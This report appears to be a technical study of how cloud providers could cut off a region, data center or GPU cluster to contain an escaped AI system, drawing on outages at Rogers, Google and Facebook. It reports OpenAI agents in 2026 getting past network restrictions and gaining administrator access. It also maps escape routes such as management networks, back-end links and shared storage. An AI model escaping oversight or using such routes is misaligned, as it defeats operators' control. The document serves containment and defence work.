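Rogers, a Canadian carrier, had a longer outage in which more than 12 million customers lost service. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, staff deleted a filter from some routers at 4:43 a.m. during an upgrade. Routing information then flooded the network's core routers, which crashed within minutes. Service came back gradually over about 26 hours.

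Rogers' management network ran over its core network, so when the core failed, staff working remotely lost access to the equipment they needed to repair. The operations center had no backup line from another carrier, and employees relied on Rogers phones and Rogers home internet to talk to each other.

Rogers staff reached the operations center 2 hours and 7 minutes after the outage began. Nearly five hours in, the company sent SIM cards from other carriers to its remote sites so that people there could use their phones. Without the error logs from the failed routers, the engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and at first suspected the wrong one.

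A team that isolates a region on purpose could face the same delays in reaching buildings and contacting colleagues, though it shouldn't need 14 hours to find out what it had disconnected. Rogers also took almost four hours to warn the companies that connect emergency calls, and said it could not have done so earlier because its operations center had no connection. Responders to an AI emergency might have to warn other cloud providers just as urgently, in case a copy of the system had reached them.

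Rogers has since built a physically separate management network and added lines from other carriers at critical sites. It has also given everyone on its incident and crisis teams SIM cards from other carriers.

As another improvement, Rogers set its core routers to return automatically to their previous settings if a change fails. Some routers also do this when an engineer loses access before confirming a change. This keeps a company from locking itself out by mistake, but it could also reverse a deliberate cut a few minutes after engineers make it. To prevent that, the engineers have to confirm the change before their own connection drops or turn the feature off first.

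### The management network as a path out

After these outages, the obvious remedy was a management network that keeps working whatever happens to the production network. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* describes its purpose as secure and continuous access to critical equipment, even during disruptions. In an AI emergency, that continuity is also a danger, because an AI system that can get onto the management network still has a connection to the outside after the production network is cut off.

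An out-of-band connection may be too slow to move a model's weights quickly, but management commands are short, so its speed matters less than what the network controls. An AI system with access to the network might be able to restart servers that the operators had shut down, or take over machines unrelated to the incident. It might also reach the routers that enforce the isolation and turn their links back on. Unplugging the cables for those links prevents this, because no command can reconnect them.

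BMCs are a particular worry. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said in a 2023 NSA press release that people frequently overlook BMC security. Guidance from CISA and the NSA, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, advises treating even an unused BMC as if someone may one day activate it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* reports that in June 2025 CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, the first BMC flaw it had listed.

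Good design makes the management network harder to reach. The NSA recommends connecting administrators' workstations only to that network. It also recommends using console servers for the most critical devices, so that a compromised device can't use the network to attack others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends preventing devices from managing each other. The NSA warns against sharing a login server between the production and management networks, because an attacker who takes it over can cross from one to the other.

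These measures mostly keep an intruder on the production network out of the management network. They help much less if the AI system already has an administrator's credentials or if the operator assigned it to run the equipment. A company that uses AI agents to maintain its data centers may have given them access to the management network, and would have to revoke that access before relying on the network in an emergency.

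### Four ways to handle the management network

Operators who isolate a region must decide what to do with the management network. The table compares four choices for the imaginary region with three availability zones and two transit centers, assuming one building per zone. The staff numbers are rough estimates for 24-hour cover by pairs of people in three shifts.

| Choice | Speed | Main risk | People needed per day |
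|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | Commands take seconds from anywhere | The AI system uses it to reach the outside or reverse the cut | 6 |
| Let data out but no commands in | Remote staff see problems at once, but someone on site has to fix them | Data can still leave, though only to the operators' own computer | 18 |
| Cut its outside links and use staffed terminals on site | Seconds once staff are at the terminals, perhaps hours if they have to travel | The AI system takes over other machines in the region | 12 |
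| Cut it completely and send people to the equipment | Hours to get started, then minutes for each device | Staff can't control many machines at once | 30 |

Leaving the management network up makes sense when operators are only blocking one tenant's outgoing traffic and have no sign that the AI system has administrator access. Two operators per shift can do the work from home, one typing and the other checking. If the AI system might have stolen management credentials, leaving the network up keeps open the connection that would be most useful to it.

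A one-way link can use a data diode, which physically allows signals to travel in only one direction. If the diode points outward, the region can send temperatures, power readings and logs to remote staff, but nobody can send anything back through it. The table allows for one pair to watch the data and two pairs on site to act on it.

An AI system that controls the logs could put stolen data in them, but the data would arrive only at a computer that the operators chose. They should keep that computer off every other network. They can also limit the transfer speed. At 1 kbit/s, a 1.05 TB set of weights would take about 266 years to send. A short message designed to mislead whoever reads the logs would still get through, so readings from separate power meters and temperature sensors would be safer to send than text from the affected servers.

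A diode could instead point inward, so that staff could send commands but no data could leave. But most login systems need replies to work, and staff wouldn't be able to see what their commands had done. An outside accomplice who got access to the sending end could also send instructions to the AI system.

With staffed terminals on site, the management network keeps working inside the region but has no link to the outside. Two pairs of staff per shift, in different buildings, could still control every machine. The NSA recommends at least two management workstations anyway, in case one fails. The operators would have to bring in laptops with freshly installed software and forbid anyone to connect a phone to them, since a phone could become a new link to the internet. This arrangement seems best for most regional cuts because it removes the outside link but keeps fast control. Adding an outward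 data diode for sensor readings would let a larger team help from elsewhere.

Keeping the management network running is the wrong choice if the AI system has already reached it, because the system could use it against other machines in the region or the equipment that cools them. The operators should then cut the management network completely, and technicians would connect a laptop directly to each router's console port. The 30 people in the table would provide one pair at each of the five sites on every shift, which should be enough for the routers and power switches.

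Without a management network, handling each server in person could take days at a large site. Amazon's Project Rainier has half a million chips in about 31,000 servers. If each server took five minutes, twenty technicians working separately, day and night, would need more than five days. Switching off power to whole rows of racks would be much faster, but it would erase the evidence in the servers' memory.

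If the weights could be leaving the site, waiting two hours for staff to arrive would defeat the purpose of cutting the network. Operators could instead cut the production and management links immediately and accept a period without any control. The risk is lower if the cooling and fire systems can run without a network and someone is always on site who can call for help on an ordinary phone.

### Testing access before an emergency

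Facebook regularly took a service, a data center or an entire region offline to practice for failures, but it had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone. Rogers had also held drills, but they hadn't revealed that staff lacked backup phones or that the operations center lacked a backup line. Xona Partners recommended going beyond "tabletop" drills, in which people only talk through a scenario. The following tests would find most of the faults behind the two lockouts. They would also find the opposite fault, a management network that the AI system can reach.

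1. During planned maintenance, disconnect the production network at one small site. Ask on-call engineers at home to log in to a router, a management switch and a server's BMC, then change a harmless setting on each.
2. Repeat this with DNS and the central login system blocked. The engineers should have only the printed addresses and the emergency accounts.
3. Ask the outside carrier to trace the management circuit from end to end. Two companies' lines can run through the same fiber, and a carrier may even lease part of its route from the cloud provider.
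4. Call the emergency staff at night without warning and forbid them to use company phones or chat. Measure the time from the first call until someone types a command at a router in each building. Disconnect the door-badge system from its central server as well, because a real cut might do the same.
5. Place a test program with administrator rights on an ordinary server and have a security team use it to look for a way onto the management network. If the team finds one, check whether it leads to other servers' BMCs, the routers at the region's edge or the outside circuit.

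The first four tests could cause an outage or delay the response to a real one, so operators should start with a site that serves few customers. They should repeat the tests whenever they change carriers, login systems or routers. If the security team reaches the management network in the fifth test, operators should plan to cut that network's outside links in any real emergency. They should keep that plan in place until they have fixed the fault and the team has repeated the test.

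## Cutting a region off from the internet and the provider's backbone

Operators who have secured their own access can disconnect a region in several ways, from changing a software setting to unplugging a cable. Each method leaves something connected, and some are much easier to reverse than others. A customer cutting off its own applications faces the same choices on a small scale, and the UK's Ministry of Justice has published its instructions for doing that.

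### Cutting off one customer's network

The Ministry of Justice's *Revoke network access if required* explains how engineers can isolate compromised applications that the ministry runs on AWS. If the incident involves only one application, they delete all the rules in its security groups, which list the traffic that may enter or leave a machine. A security group with no rules allows no traffic, but AWS can let connections that are already open continue for a while. Access control lists don't have this delay because AWS applies them to every packet entering or leaving part of a network.

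The wider measures affect every application in the same virtual network, a customer's private section of the cloud. An engineer blocks traffic to the internet by adding rule 4999, which denies all addresses, to three access control lists. AWS applies rules in numerical order and the ministry numbers its internet rules from 5000, so the new rule takes effect before them. Traffic to the ministry's other networks continues because the rules that allow it have lower numbers.

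The engineer keeps out visitors from the internet by removing the network's route to its internet gateway. Packets from outside may still arrive, but the application can't answer them. The most drastic step is to delete the connection to the transit gateway, the hub that joins the ministry's networks. The ministry suggests this when nobody is sure where the problem is.

Before making the cuts, engineers have to stop the automatic jobs that run Terraform, a program that builds the network from a written description and would restore any settings that no longer match it. After the incident, they run Terraform again to undo most of the cuts. It doesn't detect rule 4999, so somebody has to delete that rule by hand, and it may fail to restore the transit gateway connection for a couple of hours.

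The ministry asks engineers to contact the affected teams first. CISA's *Disconnect Internet-facing Boundary Controllers* (2025) says that disconnecting a whole organization "all-at-once" can catch an intruder off guard and limit their response, which is a reason for more secrecy. An AI system that could read staff messages might learn of the cut from the warning, so operators should warn the teams by phone or tell them after the cut is complete.

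CISA considers physical disconnection the straightforward method. Where that isn't feasible, it suggests firewall rules that block the infected machines, but these work only if responders have identified every infected machine. It also warns that any connection left active can reduce or eliminate the benefit of isolation. Organizations should prepare a list of systems they can't disconnect, workarounds for business operations that will stop, another way to communicate, and the steps for reconnecting.

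### Six methods compared

Cutting off a region requires similar operations on much larger equipment. The times in the table are estimates based on how such equipment normally behaves, and they assume the person making the change already has access.

| Method | What it stops | What it leaves | Time to take effect | How to reverse it | Who can reverse it remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tenant's route to the internet | The tenant's packets to the internet through that gateway | Incoming packets, private links and other gateways | Seconds | Restore the route | The tenant's administrators or the provider |
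| Filter traffic at the border | Whatever the rule covers, in one or both directions | Any exceptions, and any border router without the rule | Seconds to minutes | Delete the rule | Anyone who can configure the routers, or automation that restores old settings |
| Withdraw BGP routes | Incoming packets, including replies | Outgoing packets | Usually a few minutes | Announce the routes again | Anyone who can configure the routers, or automation |
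| Shut router interfaces | All traffic on those links | Every other link | Seconds | One command per interface | Anyone who can log in to the router |
| Switch off optical equipment | Every link that the equipment carries | Links on other fiber, including backup paths | Seconds | Switch it on and readjust the signal, which may take hours | The provider's optical team or the cable's operator |
| Unplug fiber | All traffic on that fiber | Other fibers and wireless links | Seconds per cable | Plug it back in | Nobody |

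Withdrawing BGP routes is the method most likely to mislead, because the region looks offline from outside while a program inside can still send a password to an accomplice. Operators can block outgoing traffic too by ending the BGP sessions, which makes a router discard the routes it learned from its neighbor. The router will still follow any manually entered routes.

Withdrawing a region's route announcements from the internet may not stop all incoming traffic. Large providers can announce the same addresses from many places, so a packet for Virginia might enter Amazon's network in Spain and cross the Atlantic on the backbone. Operators also have to remove the region's routes from the backbone.

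A filter can block traffic in both directions without changing any routes. The routers can count the packets they drop, which shows responders which machines are still sending outbound traffic. But a filter is a rule on a network that remains connected, and OpenAI's agents got past restrictions of that kind in July and September 2026. Operators should therefore use filters to gain time to physically disconnect the region.

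### The order for a whole region

A network reroutes traffic around missing links, so closing them one by one does very little to isolate a region until the last one is down. *Maelstrom*, a 2018 paper by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues on how Facebook handles the loss of a data center, reports that a single cut fiber almost never disconnects one. Traffic moves to other paths, often within tens of seconds. In one incident, fiber cuts removed more than 85% of the backbone capacity between a data center and the rest of the company. Facebook used the remaining capacity to keep copying data into the building. An AI system could have used the same capacity to send data out.

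Fiber cuts, router errors and power failures happened somewhere on Facebook's network every day, according to *A Social Network Under Social Distancing*. *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking* (2023) explains that cloud engineers also turn off faulty links and switches while they wait for repairs, which can take days for an optical link.

A backbone link has a router at each end, and the provider can disable the link at the router outside the region. An AI system that controlled routers inside the region could not reopen the link from its own side. Engineers in other regions would also still be able to reach the outside router after disabling the link. Carriers and internet exchanges can likewise disable the region's internet links at their ends.

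For a region with working controls, a reasonable order would be:

1. Stop the automation that would restore links or settings in that region, and save a copy of the current configuration somewhere else.
2. Switch on a filter that blocks both directions on every border and backbone router at the same moment, using the outside ends where possible.
3. Shut the router interfaces, starting with the fastest links. This also ends the BGP sessions on those links, so the neighboring routers remove the region's routes by themselves.
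4. Check that no other site is still announcing the region's addresses.
5. Unplug the fibers, and label each one so that staff can put it back in the right port.

Switching off optical equipment is mainly useful when nobody is near enough to unplug the fiber. One device may carry dozens of router links, so switching it off can cut them all at once. If the AI system may have taken over the control plane, technicians should unplug the fiber first.

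### Draining a region first

The orderly way to take a site out of service is to drain it, moving its traffic elsewhere before disconnecting anything. Facebook built a system called Maelstrom for this and had used it during more than 100 outages by 2018. User requests first reached one of Facebook's edge sites, where a setting determined what share of them went to each data center. Operators reduced the failing data center's share to zero in steps to avoid overloading the others.

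Ordinary web requests needed nothing more. A messaging service keeps each user attached to a particular machine, so Maelstrom sent new sessions elsewhere and then restarted the old jobs to make the remaining users reconnect. For a database, it made a copy in another data center the main one.

| What Facebook drained | Time |
|---|---|
| Web traffic | 10 minutes |
| All user-facing traffic | 40 minutes |
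| All traffic, including internal services | 110 minutes |

Veeraraghavan and colleagues took these times from a real disaster in which Facebook drained a whole data center. They calculated that draining the services one after another would have taken 6.3 times as long, or more than 11 hours. In the fiber-cut incident, a full drain took about an hour and a half.

A cloud provider would probably be slower than Facebook, which ran all its own services and could decide where each one ran. A provider usually can't move a customer's database to another region unless the customer has arranged for it. The other regions also need spare capacity to take on the extra work. Meta decided to pay for enough to absorb the loss of any one region, according to @Scale (2023).

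Draining protects customers, but it is a poor way to contain an AI system. All the links stay up during those 110 minutes, which is long enough to copy a large model's weights many times at data-center speeds. The drain also moves work to healthy sites, possibly including the AI system's own. If the system's notes and unfinished tasks are in a database, promoting a copy of that database at another site gives the system what it needs to continue there.

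Veeraraghavan and colleagues describe a similar danger with ordinary faults. If a malicious request caused the outage, sending the same traffic to healthy data centers will spread it. Facebook therefore moved only a little traffic at first and watched how the other sites reacted. This catches a request that crashes servers immediately, but an AI system could behave normally at the new site for as long as anyone was watching.

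If the AI system seems to be confined to one tenant or cluster, operators can block that tenant or cluster immediately, move all other workloads out, and then cut off the region. If it has already spread to other machines, they should cut off the whole region without waiting for workloads to move.

Facebook has also practiced something close to a region-wide cut. Every quarter it ran a "storm test", in which it drained all the traffic between services, stopped copying data, and isolated a data center with access control lists. A provider could use similar tests to measure how long its own cut takes.

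### Google's accidental cut of June 2, 2019

Google once disconnected several of its regions by mistake, and the incident shows how quickly routes can disappear and how long they can take to restore. According to Google Cloud (2019), maintenance began at one physical location at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, and automation software listed the jobs to stop there. Because of two wrong settings and a bug, the list included the network control jobs at that location and several others, and the software stopped them all.

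Google had designed its network to "fail static", a temporary form of static stability, so it kept running for a few minutes without its control plane. Then the BGP routes between some of the affected locations disappeared, and users began to notice between 11:47 and 11:49. Machines in four regions (Northern Virginia, Los Angeles, Montreal and São Paulo) became inaccessible, and other regions in the eastern and central United States lost packets because the remaining links were congested.

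Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their tools relied on the same congested links. Their backup plans, such as traveling to secure facilities and giving less important traffic a lower priority, also took time. They found the cause and halted the automation at 13:01. The stopped jobs had lost their configuration, so engineers had to rebuild it and could not begin distributing it until 14:03. Capacity started to return at 15:19, and full service was restored at 16:10, almost four and a half hours after the maintenance began. Private network gateways in three regions took another 20 minutes, because a safety feature had locked their settings to protect them from bad changes.

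So a large provider's routes can disappear within minutes, at least inside its own network. But shutting down the network's control plane would be an unreliable way to isolate a region on purpose, because the delay is unpredictable and Google planned after the incident to make its network run longer without the control plane.

Even the "inaccessible" regions were not completely cut off. Customers' private circuits into them lost between 50% and 100% of their packets, and a program can usually get data across a link that loses half its packets by resending the lost ones. Over the whole incident, 43% of requests for files stored in Montreal failed, though some of the successful ones may have come from inside the region. A region can therefore be useless to most customers while an AI system inside it can still send data out.

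### Safety checks that resist a sudden cut

Google responded by changing its software to reject any request to stop jobs at several locations at once, no matter who sent it. Other providers have similar protections. Facebook rolled out software and settings one location at a time, and Amazon's staff commonly change one availability zone at a time. Maelstrom checked the health of each service before and after every step of a drain. If something looked wrong, it stopped until a person intervened.

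These checks exist because sudden changes across a whole region have nearly always been mistakes, and deliberate isolation would look the same to the software. Making the cut in stages would satisfy the checks but leave the region connected in the meantime. If engineers disconnected one zone and waited an hour to check the effects, machines in that zone could still reach the internet through the other two.

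Providers could instead prepare a separate emergency command, with limits that make it safe to exempt from the usual stages. It might work on only one named region at a time, require approval from two people, and be able to close links but not open them. Anyone who stole the credentials could still take a region offline, but they could not use the command to reconnect an isolated AI system. The one-region limit would also keep an error from spreading as it did at Google.

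Maelstrom is a precedent for overriding the checks. Operators could skip certain conditions in a real disaster, and Facebook recorded each case and later reviewed it.

### How fast laboratories aim to respond

A provider usually can't start cutting off a region until somebody tells it that an AI system is out of control. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of sending an alert within 30 minutes after the company's monitoring detects worrying activity. A highest-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity.

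When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay can't show how quickly people would have acted on the alert.

They took about two and a half hours in September. Yeniçağ's *OpenAI'ın yapay zekaları DNS protokolü üzerinden internete sızdı* puts the top-priority alert at 10:02, so the run should have stopped by about 10:32 if the 30-minute rule covered it.

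OpenAI also found earlier cases that its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had sometimes counted as a sign that it hadn't reached outside the network. Responders should check whether anything left the network, even if the agent gained nothing from it.

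In November 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to stop research jobs. Raj (2026) writes in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with a central service called Control Room before producing any output. After someone orders a stop, the job can keep getting output for at most 35 seconds. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the research program itself may keep running, and OpenAI has published no independent test results.

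If Control Room is unavailable, the software refuses all requests. This rule applied to frontier research at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Isolating a research cluster might therefore also stop the models inside it, if the cut separated them from every copy of Control Room and the AI system hadn't tampered with the check.

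All these limits depend on monitoring detecting a problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says Anthropic focuses more on detection than on automatic shutdown. In the company's tests of 40 simulated attacks, monitoring missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

### From alarm to silence

The table estimates how long it would take to cut the 16 main paths of the imaginary region's 122. These are the carriers, the exchanges, the backbone and the GPU cluster's two private routes. Cutting the smaller paths, such as customers' circuits and modems, would take longer.

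| Stage | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: from the escape to the alert | 30 minutes (replay) | 11 days (measured) |
| Triage: deciding whether the alert is real | 30 minutes (rule) | 2 hours 30 minutes (measured) |
| Authority: approving the cut | 10 minutes (estimate) | 4 hours (estimate) |
| Access: getting engineers to working controls | 5 minutes (estimate) | 2 hours (estimate) |
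| Execution: closing the 16 paths | 10 minutes (estimate) | 5 hours 20 minutes (estimate) |
| Convergence: waiting for routers to settle on the new routes | 5 minutes (estimate) | 5 minutes (estimate) |
| Total from alert to silence | 1 hour | 13 hours 55 minutes |

The detection and triage figures come from OpenAI, and the unprepared case combines the slow detection in July with the slow stop in September. The prepared operator has two people on call who can approve the cut, staff already at a terminal, and a tested filter ready to load. The unprepared operator has to wake executives and lawyers and send people to the site. An engineer then needs about 20 minutes per path to find the right port, check who uses it and shut it. Five minutes for convergence is a cautious estimate, because users noticed Google's failure within four minutes, including the time the network ran without its control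 plane.

These totals hold only if the cut works the first time. In the unprepared case, automation might reopen a link, or traffic might shift to a backup path the operators had missed, and they might not find out until they tested the region from outside.

The prepared operator could cut the hour to 45 minutes by getting approval and putting engineers in place during triage. That is still too slow to prevent a fast theft, because copying a 1.05 TB model out over a 10 Gbit/s link takes only 14 minutes. Operators should therefore block the suspect tenant or cluster as soon as the alert arrives, then use the 45 minutes to decide whether the rest of the region has to go offline too. If the alert is a false alarm, one customer or research team loses half an hour's work.

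The unprepared operator spends more than nine of its fourteen hours getting approval and finding the right ports. It could have done both in advance, though it would have to recheck the list of ports whenever the network changed.

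## Separating a GPU cluster from the rest of its data center

If an AI system has stayed inside one GPU cluster, operators can disconnect that cluster and leave the rest of the region online. But a cluster has several networks, and each server connects to more than one of them, so blocking the obvious connection out of the cluster may leave another open through a neighboring server.

### The networks in a large cluster

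Meta's two flagship clusters of 2024 each had 24,576 GPUs in 3,072 servers, according to *meta's h100 clusters*, a page on supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood's website. Each cluster has eight pods of 192 racks, with two servers in each rack.

The back-end network, which carries data between the GPUs, is InfiniBand in one cluster and Ethernet in the other. InfiniBand was built for supercomputers and has its own switches and addresses, while Ethernet is the usual data center standard. Both networks run at 400 Gbit/s per connection, and Meta used the Ethernet cluster to train Llama 3 (Meta, 2024). Both also support remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another server's memory without going through the operating system. Bypassing the operating system makes transfers fast, but the traffic also bypasses any firewall that runs there.

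In the Ethernet back end that Meta (2024) describes, each rack has a training switch, cluster switches connect the racks of a pod, and aggregator switches connect the pods within a building. The links between pods have less capacity by design. The GPUs in one pod can exchange about 1,230 Tbit/s among themselves, but only a seventh of that can leave the pod.

Every rack also connects to the front-end network, which brings in training data and carries away checkpoints and logs.

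| Network | What it connects | Does it lead out of the cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU links | GPUs in the same server or rack | No |
| Back-end | All the GPU servers | Not in Meta's design, but some companies extend it to other sites |
| Front-end | GPU servers with storage, users, logs and schedulers | Yes, this is the main way out |
| Storage | GPU servers with shared files | Yes; at Meta it is part of the front end, but some clusters give it a separate network |
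| Management | Staff with switches and servers | Yes, if it has outside links |

The back end can provide a route out of the cluster even if it doesn't extend beyond the building. Suppose operators close the front-end connections of every server they suspect but leave those of other servers on the same back end open. If the AI system can run a program on one of those other servers, it could send data there across the back end, and that server could send the data out through its front-end connection. Closing 99.9% of the front-end connections in a cluster of this size would still leave three servers connected. At data-center speeds, even one of them could send out a large model's weights within minutes.

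Shared storage can also carry data out of the cluster. If the cluster can still write to a file system that other machines use, a program on one of those machines can read whatever the AI system saves there, even though no packet travels directly between them. Operators therefore have to cut the cluster off from storage as well as from users, and accept that it can no longer save its work.

### Controls inside and outside the servers

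The most important difference between the controls is where they take effect. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster. An AI system with that access can change any rule that the servers' operating systems enforce, so operators need at least one control that works outside the servers.

| Control | Where it takes effect | What it can cut | Could the AI system undo it from the servers? |
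|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the scheduler | The scheduler's own computer | Nothing; it only prevents new jobs | It may not need to, because running jobs usually continue |
| Virtual-network rules in host software | The server | Front end | Yes, if it controls the host |
| Rules on a card with its own processor | The card | Any network that runs through the card | Not if the operator has locked the card |
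| InfiniBand partition keys | Network cards, and switches that check keys | Back end | Only if it can reach the subnet manager or alter the cards, where switches don't check |
| Closing switch ports | The switch | Any network on that switch | Only if it can log in to the switch or its management software |
| Unplugging uplinks | The cable | Any network on that cable | No |

Stopping the scheduler is a useful first step because it keeps an interrupted job from restarting somewhere else. But cancelling a running job normally relies on a helper program on each server, and an AI system that controls the server could disable that program.

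Virtual-network rules are the quickest way to block a single tenant. For a rented virtual machine, the provider often enforces these rules in software on the physical host, outside the machine the customer controls. That is enough if the AI system is still inside its virtual machine. But many AI customers rent whole servers, where the provider has no software on the main processor to enforce the rules.

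For this reason some providers put the rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The server sends its packets to the card, and the card decides which ones to forward. The provider has to configure the card so that the server's administrator can't change its settings, since some cards allow this by default. DPUs often handle only the front end, while plainer cards handle the back end, so a rule on the DPU would have no effect on traffic between GPUs.

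InfiniBand divides a back end using its own system of partition keys. Each port holds a list of keys, and two ports can exchange ordinary traffic only if they share a key and at least one of them is a full member of that key's group. The receiving network card discards packets with the wrong key, and switches can check keys too if the operator has turned this on. Checking at the switches is better because the card sits inside a server that the AI system may control.

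The partition keys come from the subnet manager, a program that gives every port an address, calculates the routes and writes the lists. It may run on a switch, a dedicated machine or an ordinary server. If that server is in the suspect cluster, the AI system may be able to rewrite the partitions, so operators should move the subnet manager before relying on them. Turning off the subnet manager would not isolate anything, because the switches would keep forwarding packets along their existing routes. An Ethernet back end has no partition keys, but its switches can enforce similar rules.

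Closing ports works on either kind of network. In a cluster like Meta's, operators could close either the 3,072 or more ports that face the servers or the uplinks from each rack's front-end switch. Designs vary, but if every rack has one such switch with four uplinks, there are 6,144 uplinks. Software can close them all in parallel, while twenty technicians taking 20 seconds per cable would need about an hour and 40 minutes to unplug them. Cutting one layer higher may be quicker because fewer cables leave that part of the building, but other machines may share those cables.

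Operators could sensibly start by holding the scheduler, then close the front-end and storage ports from the switches, then close any back-end links to other clusters, and finally unplug the closed connections. If they suspect only some of the pods, they can also close the aggregator switches, which would leave eight back-end networks, each with 3,072 GPUs, that can't reach one another.

### What happens to a training run

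Large training runs are usually synchronous, with every GPU waiting for the others after each step. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, the cluster holds M replicas of the model. Each replica *m* works through its own share of the data and calculates a gradient *g*<sub>m</sub>, the direction in which to change the weights *θ*. The GPUs average the gradients and all make the same change:

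θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η × (g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>M</sub>) / M

Here η sets the size of the change (real runs use a more elaborate version of this rule). If one group of GPUs can't deliver its gradient, no group can calculate the average. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, points out that one slow or failed device is enough to stall the run.

If operators split the back end during a run, the GPUs on both sides wait, for a time that depends on several timers. According to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, NCCL, NVIDIA's software for communication between GPUs, by default has an InfiniBand card wait about 4.3 seconds for an acknowledgment and retry seven times, so the connection fails after roughly half a minute. An administrator can raise the 4.3-second wait to almost two and a half hours, or make it infinite.

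The training program has its own timer. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017, updated June 2026), the manual for the most widely used training software, lists a default timeout of 10 minutes for jobs that use NCCL and 30 minutes for others. When the time runs out, PyTorch abandons the operation and deliberately crashes the process, because continuing might mean using corrupted data. A separate monitor can also end the process if the part that watches for timeouts gets stuck.

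A crash frees the GPUs' memory, which may hold evidence. If investigators cut the back end, they have at most ten minutes to collect that evidence under the default settings, and possibly much less if the program stops at the first connection error. They could instead cut only the front end, provided they have found every other route out of the cluster.

After a crash, the launcher normally tries to restart the job from its last checkpoint. The processes first have to find each other over the network, and PyTorch makes each one wait until all have joined, so the job cannot restart while the cut still separates them. If only the front end is down, they may be able to find each other over the back end. They would also need a checkpoint, but they may be able to get one without the storage system. According to *multicluster training*, another page on Lockwood's website, Google has kept several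 replicas of a model in one group of machines to make restarts faster.

There is no standard interval between checkpoints. Saving more often takes more computing time but reduces the work lost in a crash. A common rule of thumb puts the best interval at about √(2 × S × F), where S is the time a save takes and F is the cluster's average time between failures. Dividing one chip's average time between failures by the number of chips gives an estimate of F. If each of Meta's 24,576 GPUs failed once a year, the cluster would have a failure about every 21 minutes. With 30-second saves, the rule gives an interval of just under five minutes. If each GPU failed once in five years, the interval would be about ten minutes.

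A mistaken cut would therefore set a run like this back by perhaps ten minutes of completed training, plus the time spent stalled and restarting. That matters when thousands of expensive GPUs are idle, but it is small compared with the weeks a large run takes. Operators have little reason to delay a cut just to protect the run.

Cutting only the front end has a less predictable effect. The gradients travel on the back end, so the servers can still average them, and the run continues until it needs something from outside. Meta's servers fetch training data over the front end, so they would eventually run out. But a text training set is small enough to store locally. At four bytes each, 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) take up 60 TB, or about 20 GB for each of 3,072 servers. A developer who had copied the data to local disks in advance could train for weeks without the front end, until a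 failed save or a broken chip stopped the run. Operators who want to stop training should therefore stop the run directly instead of relying on a front-end cut.

Jobs don't always need the back end either. According to NVIDIA's documentation, NCCL can automatically fall back to another type of network unless an administrator specifies which one to use. If operators cut only the back end, a restarted job might run over the front end, though very slowly.

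### What happens to a model that is answering requests

Inference needs far less communication than training. Once the weights are in GPU memory, a model can keep producing output without access to storage, so cutting the front-end network mainly stops user requests from reaching it. An ordinary chatbot would then sit idle, but an agent could keep working if its controlling program runs inside the same cluster. That program could keep sending tasks to the model and running the model's commands on any machine it can still reach.

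Splitting the back end won't necessarily stop inference, because even a very large model may fit in one rack. A rack at Microsoft's newest AI sites directly connects up to 72 GPUs and has more than 14 TB of shared memory, enough for 13 copies of a model with 1.05 TB of weights. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the same model takes 525 GB and would just about fit on a single Meta server, which has eight GPUs with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total.

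To stop a model like this, operators have to end its processes or cut the power.

### Training runs that span several sites

Developers increasingly train one model in more than one building. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) attributes this to limits on power and permits, and sometimes to data that can't legally leave a location. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers since at least 2023, and *FoMoE* (2026) gives Gemini 2.5 as a more recent example. Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire, so a signal takes nearly 6 milliseconds one way through the fiber.

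Microsoft designed its AI WAN to extend GPU networks across sites. Closing every front-end port at the Wisconsin site would therefore not isolate it, because data could cross the AI WAN to Atlanta and leave through the front end there.

Cutting the long-distance links may stop the run, depending on how the developer has organized it. If all the sites have to synchronize at every step, losing one stalls them all, though some "elastic" synchronous systems can drop the missing machines and continue on the rest after a pause. Google has tested a more loosely synchronized arrangement that doesn't need the pause.

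*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method that splits a training run among "learners", groups of chips that each train a full copy of the model. Each learner divides its weights into 24 fragments. At every step it sends one fragment to a central program, the synchronizer, which combines it with the same fragment from other learners and returns the result. The learner keeps training without waiting for the synchronizer or the other learners. In most of the experiments, the synchronizer needed input from only one learner to proceed.

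In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, an elastic run with a single learner did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% with eight learners. Without elasticity, the single learner did useful work 27% of the time.

The method also needs much less bandwidth. In Google's simulations of training across eight data centers, it needed 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Ordinary data parallelism ran more than 10 to 20 times slower over similar distances, though without the extra bandwidth that a company planning such a run would reserve.

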